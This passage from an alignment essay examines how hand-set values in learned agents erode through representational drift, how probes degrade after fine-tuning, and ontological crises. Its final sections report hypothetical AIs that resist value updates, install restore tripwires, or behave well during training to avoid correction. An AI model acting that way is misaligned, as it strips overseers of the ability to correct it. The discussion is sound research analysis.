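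The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Duan's most durable probes used XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words, and Tsatsos trained on the same set. Both results may therefore show that the distinction between these safe and unsafe requests is robust. Related concepts may not be. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the direction for truthfulness stayed much the same between base models and their post-trained versions, but the direction for refusal did not. A designer would therefore have to measure how much the model's representation of "human flourishing" itself drifts.

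AUC can also miss a kind of damage that matters for a critic, because it depends only on how a probe ranks examples and doesn't change if all the scores shift together. In Tsatsos's tests on a second set of prompts, the original probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. With the same cut-off, they flagged 38–68% on the reasoning models. An agent's choices stay the same if every thought's value shifts by the same amount, but an uneven shift can make the agent value street lamps above the moon.

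The information usually survives the update. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. He could also repair the old probes without labels. He ran the same prompts through both versions of a model, fitted a linear map from the new activity back to the old, and applied the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that a similar repair worked in all nine cases, but that a pure rotation recovered only about half the loss. Recovering the rest required stretching or mixing some directions, which the cosine rule leaves out.

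Another approach is to describe each input by its similarity to a set of fixed examples, called anchors, instead of by the raw activity it produces. For the moon, anchors might be the night sky, the tides and a few photographs. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), ordinary probes clearly deteriorated after fine-tuning, while one kind of anchored probe lost between 0.1 and 1.2 points on average on the larger of two models and less than 5 on the smaller.

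Setting a value by hand is more like editing a model than probing it, since a probe only reads from the model. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five models to strengthen or suppress the direction linked to a behaviour, then trained the models further. The training reversed less than 1% of each edit. But where the edit had suppressed a behaviour, one kind of training removed 69% of the effect on average, although only about one in a thousand training examples opposed the edit. Another kind, based on human feedback, removed 2%. The behaviour apparently returned through changes elsewhere in the model, much as weights that are free to change can cancel a locked one. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning preserves the effect of an edit better.

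Tsatsos found that some models trained only by reinforcement learning had barely changed internally. This is mildly encouraging, but those models had already learned most of what they would know about the world. An agent that keeps learning new facts for years is far more likely to reorganise its neural code.

### Drift caused by the lock

Ordinary drift has no particular tendency to weaken a hand-set value. But if errors in the critic's estimates also train the world model, locking the value can cause drift that tends to weaken it.

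MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, has a design of this kind. It plans with a learned model of the game, and the whole system is trained together to predict rewards, values and good moves. When a predicted value is wrong, training therefore changes both the part of the network that computes the value and the part that represents the situation. The model doesn't have to reproduce what the agent observes, so nothing else forces it to keep a detailed representation of the moon.

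Freezing the critic's weights in such a system doesn't stop the error from lowering the moon's activity, as the earlier example of a gated critic showed. If β is the world model's learning rate, each visit changes the activity and the value by

change in x = β δ w

change in V = β |w|² δ

With β at 0.001 and a weight of 10, the value falls by a tenth on every visit, as it did for the unprotected moon. A larger hand-set weight makes the value fall faster, because the fraction lost grows with the square of the weight. If the designer writes 20 instead of 10, the value loses four tenths on each visit. It falls to 12 and then to 7.2, which is less than the 8.1 that a weight of 10 would have left after two visits.

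These changes act along the protected direction. Suppose the weights are (10, 0), the moon's pattern is (1, 0.5), and learning adjusts the pattern directly. The first number shrinks towards 0 while the second stays at 0.5, so the pattern's angle to the weights grows from 27 degrees towards 90. The world model still has a distinct pattern for the moon, but the frozen weights give it almost no value. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a similar effect in language models trained against a frozen probe, where harmful examples moved across the probe's boundary but stayed distinguishable from harmless ones.

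The calculations are exact only if the critic is linear and the pattern can change freely. In a real network, many concepts share parameters, so changing the moon's pattern might make predictions the agent needs less accurate. That would slow the process, but the pressure to change the pattern would remain.

The agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, one of the Dreamer family, avoids this route. Its world model learns to predict observations, rewards and whether an episode will continue. The critic and actor then learn from imagined trajectories without sending their errors back into the world model. A locked critic may keep producing an error of −10 at every visit, but that error can't change how the world model represents the moon. Reward still has some influence on the code because the world model has to predict it, but the model can correctly predict that the moon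 gives no reward without weakening the moon's pattern.

Ordinary drift remains, because Dreamer's world model keeps learning from new observations. The separation also depends on where a program stops its gradients, so a designer should check the actual code by running a critic update alone and confirming that the world model's parameters don't change. Making the same separation in MuZero would be harder, since value errors are one of the main signals that train its model. The designer would have to supply another signal, such as predicting observations, or block only the errors that come from the moon.

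### Which updates should the gate let through?

A gate that follows drift has to let the weights rotate with the pattern. Rotating the weight vector w by an angle φ without changing its length changes it by 2 sin(φ/2) times that length. A rotation of 1.3 degrees, roughly the daily drift in the smell recordings, is a change of 2.3% of the length.

If the gate's limit is tighter than 2.3% a day, w can't keep up with the changing code. At 1% a day, for example, w can turn by only about 0.6 degrees a day. It falls behind by 0.7 degrees a day for as long as the pattern keeps turning the same way, and the moon's value halves in a little under three months. But a limit of 2.3% a day also lets reward erode the value through TD updates. If those updates shrink w by the full 2.3% each day, the value halves in 30 days.

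Fixing the length of w and letting only its direction change doesn't solve the problem either. Each negative error pushes w away from the moon's pattern. While w and the pattern line up exactly, the push could only shorten w, so the gate blocks all of it. Once drift opens a small angle between them, part of the push turns w and widens the angle. This continues until the angle is 90 degrees and the value is 0.

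So neither the size of an update nor the TD error that produced it is a good enough test. The table shows the TD error on a visit that ends immediately.

| Situation | Critic's value | Reward | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moon, with its original code | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| The moon, after a turn of 60 degrees | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| The moon, after a turn of 90 degrees | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Street lamps, in the moon's old direction | 10 | 0 | −10 |
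| The moon, after a turn of 60 degrees, if it really paid 10 | 5 | 10 | +5 |

The first and fourth rows have the same error, though the gate should block the update in one and allow it in the other. An error of −5 could come from a moon whose code has moved or from a moon that the designer originally valued at 5. Worse, drift makes the error smaller. When the code has turned by 90 degrees, the hand-set value has vanished, the critic's output matches the reward function, and the error is zero.

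As the last row shows, drift is seldom a problem for ordinary learned values because the positive error writes the value onto the new pattern. A value that reward doesn't support gets no such correction, so the gate needs other evidence about what the pattern represents.

One source is a label. Whenever a person or a separate detector confirms that the agent is looking at the moon, the designer can apply

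w ← w + η (10 − w·x) x

where η is a learning rate. This is essentially the rule that kept up with drift for Rule and colleagues, with a target of 10 in place of the mouse's true position. Labels for the moon alone aren't sufficient, though. Take the moon at (0.5, 0.87) and street lamps at (1, 0), with the weights still at (10, 0). Applying the rule until the moon is back at 10 gives weights of about (12.5, 4.3), and the street lamps then rise from 10 to 12.5. The gate must also admit updates that lower whatever has moved into the old direction. If the street lamps should be worth 0, the right weights are (0, 11.5).

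Realignment of the kind Duan used needs no labels. On the day of the edit, the designers record the world model's activity for a fixed set of inputs. Later they run the same inputs again and fit a map A from the new activity to the old, and the critic then computes w·(Ax). The value follows the moon's representation as it changes, the street lamps lose the value they had inherited, and the calculation doesn't use reward. If the code drifts 1.3 degrees a day, realigning about every 19 days would keep the moon's value above 9. In an agent like MuZero, realignment would also restore a pattern that value errors had shrunk, but training would immediately start shrinking it again.

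An agent in normal use doesn't receive the same inputs twice, so designers would have to pause it for each realignment. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, studied a decoder that needs neither labels nor repeated inputs after the first day. Neurons with similar roles tend to be active together, so if a neuron stops firing with one group and starts firing with another, the decoder infers that its role has changed. It uses the previous day's estimates to keep track of which neuron was which. In simulations, it stayed accurate long after a fixed decoder's accuracy had fallen to chance.

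The decoder worked best when a few neurons changed their roles abruptly, because small changes spread across all the neurons are hard to tell from noise. Micou and O'Leary estimate that abrupt jumps made up about 74% of the change in Driscoll's parietal recordings and 58% in a visual cortex dataset, with wide margins of error. Mistakes still built up from day to day, so this decoder too would eventually need a fresh label.

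A readout also cannot tell by itself whether a change in neural activity comes from a new code or from a change in the world, because it has access only to the activity. For example, if the moon's pattern starts to occur with the patterns for traffic and pavements, street lamps may have taken over the moon's old code, or the agent may have begun to watch the moon from a city.

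## When the valued concept splits

When a concept drifts, its meaning stays the same but its pattern of activity changes, so designers can find it again by mapping the new activity back to the old. A split is harder to repair because the agent has learned something that breaks the old concept into several, or leaves it corresponding to nothing, so no single new pattern is the obvious one to assign the old value to.

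Suppose an agent uses one concept for both the moon and its reflection in a lake. When it learns to tell them apart, each gets its own pattern. Realignment maps both patterns back to the old one, so the critic assigns each the old value of 10. A designer who wanted the agent to value only the moon can correct this. If "human flourishing" splits in the same way, the designers may not know which of the new concepts they wanted the agent to value.

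### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a model based on quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so the goal no longer refers to anything definite. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the set of things and states that a model of the world includes.

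An agent that only maximises a reward signal avoids the crisis, because its inputs stay the same when its ontology changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the signal is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and the agent may manipulate it. Byrnes distrusts reward functions for much the same reason.

De Blanc's alternative is to translate each state of the new model back into the old one and score it there. If φ(o | s) is the probability that new state s corresponds to old state o, then

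U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U_old(o)

A second map translates from old to new. A good pair of maps lets you use either model in place of the other. If you translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate that result back into the new model, you should get nearly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same observations. De Blanc measured the mismatches with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and used a program to search for the maps with the smallest total divergence.

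In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best result from ten runs was this map:

| New position | Old position it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
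| 3 | 2 or 3, with probabilities of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The new right end gets all the utility, as most people would expect. But a goal in the middle of the corridor would have split. If the programmer had put a value of 10 on old position 2, this map would give 10 to new position 2 and about 5 to new position 3. Whether that is right depends on why the programmer valued the old position. If the reason was its window, perhaps only one of the two new positions has the window. The map can't reflect the programmer's reason, because it depends only on how the positions connect and what the agent observes in them.

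De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and becomes too slow for large ones. It also requires the programmer to understand the initial ontology well enough to assign utilities by hand, which may not be possible if the agent learned its model from experience.

Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, asks how people cope with the same problem. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around the house, until a prankster replaces its everyday world model with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so the robot crashes when the new model supplies something else. According to Dai, people who learn physics avoid this by keeping their everyday model, in which the self, other people and inanimate matter are the basic categories, and consulting physics only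 for particular purposes, so they never have to decide which movements of particles amount to pain.

Dai considers this clever but doubts that it will work if people can copy themselves many times or merge into group minds without clear boundaries. One reader asked how someone who wants everyone's views to count equally should treat a person who has made a huge number of copies of themselves. Dai also thinks the problem may have no solution. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would want a principled translation of their values, but the world models evolution gave them may be too disordered to allow one.

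There is little evidence that people can get through a severe crisis of this kind. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear example, since goals that rested on the faith may stop making sense. Dai replies that this is a mild case at most, because a world of people and matter without gods is very similar to the same world with gods. A commenter objected that losing God completely changes what matters to someone who puts avoiding God's displeasure above everything else. One reply was that religious people often break what they believe are God's commands, so they probably cared about other things all along.

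### What a frozen value does after a split

Byrnes describes a concept like "human flourishing" as a fuzzy bundle of associations that change as one learns more. Today these associations mostly occur together, but future technology could separate them, for example by merging human brains with computers.

Suppose the concept's weight is frozen at 10, and its activity is the average of how well a situation matches four associations: contentment, long life, freedom and a human body. A good life today matches all four, so the concept's activity is 1 and the life's value is 10. The AI then compares two plans. In the first, people replace their bodies with machines and live long, free and contented lives. In the second, the AI forbids this and keeps people alive and contented in their present bodies. Each plan matches three of the four associations, so each has a value of 7.5.

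Further learning can then determine which plan scores higher, for reasons unrelated to ethics. If the share of "human body" in the concept rises from 25% to 26% and that of "freedom" falls to 24%, the first plan scores 7.4 and the second 7.6, and the AI stops people from altering themselves. The weight of 10 has not changed. Byrnes accepts that an AI built on his 2023 plan might act like this, because altered humans are a poor match for "human" flourishing.

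A concept can also split without exotic technology. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes an AI that values being helpful and could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their religion. The person might end up happier, which fits one part of what "helpful" means, but they haven't asked for this and would probably object, which conflicts with another part. Byrnes thinks a human in this position would keep thinking and consulting their social instincts until they came to feel some way about it. An AI without those instincts would do something else, and he lists three possibilities, depending on its code.

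One is that it forms a preference more or less at random, as in the example of the two plans.

An agent whose valued concept splits may also come to dislike every option and do nothing until other AIs outcompete it. Designers might cause this themselves. Byrnes has considered a monitor that makes an agent treat a plan as bad when it detects that the agent's concepts are breaking down, perhaps because the agent's prediction errors keep switching between positive and negative as it considers different aspects of the plan. An agent that does nothing causes little harm unless it is responsible for handling an emergency. However, Byrnes expects developers to reduce this caution until the agent does something useful, and the remaining caution may be too weak to keep it safe.

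In the last case, the agent stops using its confused old concept and builds new ones, which start with a neutral value. The frozen weight is still 10, but the old concept's activity is now 0, so it contributes nothing. If the agent used both sets of concepts for a while, ordinary TD learning could pass some value to the new ones, since a thought that always leads to the old concept approaches a value of 9. But once the old concept falls out of use, seven unrewarded visits reduce that value from 9 to 4.3. Byrnes's second protection, which prevents any other desire from becoming comparably strong, makes this worse because the successors to "human flourishing" can't inherit its full value. The agent may then end up callously indifferent to people.

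Researchers disagree about how bad the results would be. Some expect an AI with such a value to deceive people and eventually kill them, while others expect it to go wrong gradually, or to bring about a future that is good but worse than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards expecting the blatant failures, because he thinks most common-sense ideas of the good rest on confused concepts that won't survive a better understanding of the world. He admits he has no crisp argument for this.

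### Why the concept seems to extend so well

According to Byrnes, "human flourishing" sounds to many people like a safe thing to want in any future partly because of an illusion. Many words, including "flourishing", largely mean "good" or "bad", which is why people call the same trait firmness in themselves and obstinacy in others. To decide whether some strange future counts as human flourishing, you imagine it from several angles and notice whether it seems good to you. The concept seems to work in every new case because you apply all your moral feelings and reasoning to each one.

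An AI that has learned the concept by watching people has the associations but lacks the feelings that people rely on when they apply it. Byrnes therefore expects it to make mistakes that people would find surprisingly blatant. Designers could look for such mistakes by measuring the concept's activity in invented scenarios and comparing the results with their own judgements, but they would miss mistakes in scenarios nobody thought to test.

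Language models seem to be a counterexample, since they give sensible answers about whether a science-fiction scenario is good for people. Byrnes replies that these scenarios aren't really new to the models, because the internet is full of science fiction and readers' reactions to it. A better comparison would be an ancient Egyptian faced with the present day.

The argument about the illusion shows that human confidence in the concept is weak evidence that an AI would extend it well, but not that the AI would extend it badly. After a reader argued that an AI could learn to reason about new cases much as people do, Byrnes wrote that he might have been thinking about the illusion in the wrong way and was still mulling it over.

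### Byrnes's two dilemmas

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes framed these worries as two dilemmas. In the "visceral reaction updating dilemma", a system labels things as good or bad, or as honest or dishonest, and the labels train the AI's gut reactions, which influence what it wants to do. The designers must decide whether that training ever stops. The "value drift dilemma" is whether to lock in certain current values, such as the view that torture is bad.

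| Dilemma | First branch | Second branch |
|---|---|---|
| Visceral reaction updating | Keep updating from new labels. Eventually changes such as new technologies lead to situations where the labels no longer match what the designers intended. | Update for a while, then stop. As the world changes and the AI learns more, the earlier updates stop meaning what they used to. |
| Value drift | Don't lock in current values. Then nobody can work out what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. | Lock them in. This rules out future moral growth and makes the AI brittle when those radical changes come. |

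Byrnes describes repeatedly rejecting one approach because of one branch of a dilemma, then rejecting its alternative because of the opposite branch. He eventually decided that this cycle was a mistake, because humanity would face both dilemmas even if nobody could build such an AI.

If he has to choose, he tentatively prefers the first option in each case, with continued updating and no lock-in, as in human societies today, and the AI using its own foresight to preserve what matters to it. He also hopes to postpone some of the difficulty by starting with an AI that studies the dangers of more powerful AI and discusses the options with people. That AI would already be working on the problem when some of the upheaval from new technology arrived. This wouldn't postpone all of the difficulty, because he thinks careful philosophical thought alone can severely change an ontology.

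### Continued updating and specification gaming

On the first branch, continued updating erodes a value set by hand, as it eroded the moon's value. It also lets the agent learn the reward function's loopholes. Byrnes warned about this earlier, and nothing in his 2026 notes refutes that warning.

His preference makes more sense given that by 2026 he was relying mainly on better reward functions rather than on values written directly into an AI. If the reward function is good enough, continued updating keeps the agent's values close to something worth having and attached to its current concepts. A designer who still distrusts the reward function gets neither benefit, and would give up the hand-set value by taking the first branch.

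The human precedent gives only limited support. In a dialogue Byrnes writes between his pessimistic and optimistic sides, the pessimist suspects that human culture is also moving towards reward hacking, but slowly. The optimist answers that culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single powerful AI could plan ahead. That difference is real, but better planning would also help the AI find loopholes.

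One advantage of continued updating is that designers can study the reward function in advance and ask which strategies would score highly, though they won't foresee strategies that depend on technology nobody has invented. If values stop updating partway, the result depends on which desires the agent happened to learn first, and perhaps even on the random seed used in training. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* treats this unpredictability as a minor problem compared with concepts that no longer fit the world.

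Partial updating isn't necessarily a safe compromise. A reader of that essay pointed out that an agent can have both problems at once. A gate that only partly blocks updates might let the value of "human flourishing" fall by half while the concept was also splitting. The agent would then care about something the designers hadn't meant, and care about it less than they intended.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes that people, not a reward signal, should keep the value up to date. It argues that human values will change as humanity does, and that people will regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems run the world to serve values people used to hold. The AI should therefore redefine its utility function at regular intervals, whether or not its current utility function favours doing so. One version also updates the group whose values count. At each step, its existing members decide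 by consensus who counts as human, so that new kinds of beings can join.

This deals with the case of radically altered humans. People in ordinary bodies might admit people with brain implants, who would then help decide whether to admit minds running on computers. But the result could depend heavily on the order in which these questions came up. An AI that could influence the members could also influence its own future goals.

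### Can culture and reasoning extend a value?

The reader who made Byrnes reconsider the illusion argued that much of human morality is learned from culture and then extended by deliberate reasoning. For example, very few people before the 18th century had ideas like utilitarianism, but some people now feel its demands viscerally because thinking about them often has changed their feelings. An AI might extend its values to altered humans in the same way, and the reader said that Claude Opus, an Anthropic language model, already reasons well about fairly unfamiliar cases.

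Byrnes thinks today's language models behave well mainly because they learn by imitating people. He expects later systems to rely more on reinforcement learning, and perhaps not to imitate people at all. He also thinks people absorb culture because innate drives, such as the compassion behind utilitarian movements, make them want to. Nobody campaigns about whether trees have an even or odd number of leaves, because no innate drive makes people care about it.

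Even if the reader is right, the reply doesn't justify a complete freeze, because reasoning can change what an agent feels about a new concept only by changing the critic, which a freeze prevents. A gate could allow changes that come from reasoning while blocking those that come from reward, but it would need some way to distinguish a sound moral argument from a convenient one. The reader was also unsure how well people handle truly unfamiliar moral questions, and could think of no fully general solution except to freeze the values together with the representations they depend on. That would prevent the agent from ever forming a better concept of flourishing.

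### Concepts sharp enough to survive

Another reply is to choose a concept so precise that no discovery will split it. Byrnes associates this hope with the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen and some researchers on "natural abstractions", concepts that very different minds form because of how the world is structured. Wentworth, who proposed retargeting an AI's search, gives daytime as an example. Light readings from many places in one area rise and fall together, so any observer who tries to summarise them will form a concept like "daytime".

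It matters how many human concepts are like this, and *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes two views. If natural abstraction basically works, most human concepts should carry over into an AI's ontology. If it doesn't, a faithful translation of a human concept would be very long, and any small error would make the AI's goals diverge from human goals in unfamiliar situations.

Wentworth expects an AI's new concepts to be ones people could understand. Someone who has always lived in a desert may have no concept of snow, but they can form one when they see it. But people can recognise a new thing without knowing how much to value it. Byrnes imagines being asked for the first time whether he cares about the welfare of emulated minds. He would look for analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and above all notice which thoughts made him care. Wentworth replies that an AI needn't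 share those feelings if it can model human reasoning well enough to predict the answer.

Byrnes considers the search for sharp concepts "not obviously doomed", but he knows of none that meets all his requirements. The concept must stay sharp in every future the AI could bring about, because the AI has to judge a new technology by the world that would exist after its release. It must also be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and pursuing it must help protect society from other, uncontrolled AIs. A quantity defined in basic physics might meet the first requirement, but it is hard to see why maximising it would be good for anyone.

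### Agents that guard their own values

The foresight that Byrnes counts on could work through what he calls "deliberate incomplete exploration". The agent avoids experiences that it predicts would change what it wants, so the reward function never rewards them. Byrnes's own avoidance of cigarettes is an example.

Whether an agent resists changes to its values depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes agents that use their current utility function from agents that use whichever one they will have later. Suppose an agent can keep valuing human flourishing and achieve 5 units of it, or switch to valuing something trivial and achieve 100 units of that and no flourishing. An agent using its current values scores these options 5 and 0 and refuses to switch, while one using its future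 values scores them 5 and 100 and switches.

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) bases a training plan on this tendency. Turner chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values. The story only tests whether designers can instil a chosen goal, so for this purpose it doesn't matter that the AI eventually kills everyone. The AI first learns about the world from large amounts of data and by imitating people. Then, while it is still too simple to manipulate its training, the designers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other objects put in their place. Later tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, also end near a diamond. The AI's successful decisions keep using its diamond concept, so reward keeps strengthening that concept instead of an odder one that might replace it.

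In Turner's story, the AI eventually understands its own training well enough to predict how an update would change it. It rejects plans that would make it care less about diamonds, because they would lead to fewer diamonds. It might also install tripwires that restore an earlier version of itself if its values drift, or find a way to override particular updates. Turner presents this as a plausible story with uncertainties, not as a prediction.

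The AI might not protect diamonds in particular, because it would also have acquired other motives, such as seeking power and winning games. *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* found no argument that reflection would settle on diamonds. Turner pointed to the stage at which the AI prevents its values from drifting, and to a later bargain among its motives, in which the diamond motive is strongest because of the AI's training.

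Turner also lists changes of ontology as an open problem. An AI that thinks of itself as a robot may value being near diamonds. If it then discovers that it is a program spread across a server farm, it is unclear what "near" means or whether the value still responds to anything. Byrnes can avoid cigarettes because he knows roughly what they would do to him, but an agent can't easily avoid an insight that will split one of its concepts, because predicting it in detail would mean already having it. After the split, the agent's current values can't help it choose between options they score equally.

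Foresight may also protect only some values. A reader of Byrnes's essay gave the example of somebody who hates the smell of a passage on the way to work but won't object to wearing a mask that filters the air, even though the dislike will then no longer affect their route. An agent has a reason to preserve a value that concerns the long-term future, but not a reaction to the present moment. If an AI's aversion to harming people were only a momentary reaction, its longer-term goals might lead it to find a way around the aversion.

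The same ability also protects values that the designers would want to correct. An AI that cares about smiles more than happiness may avoid situations where its designers would notice the problem, or behave well during training so that they don't change its values.

This changes what his preference for "no lock-in" means in practice. If updating continues but the AI blocks the updates it dislikes, the AI is doing the gating, and it will preserve whatever it values when it first becomes able to do so. An agent that learned to guard its values after seven unrewarded visits to the moon would preserve a value of 4.8 for the moon, along with any reward-function exploits it had learned by then.
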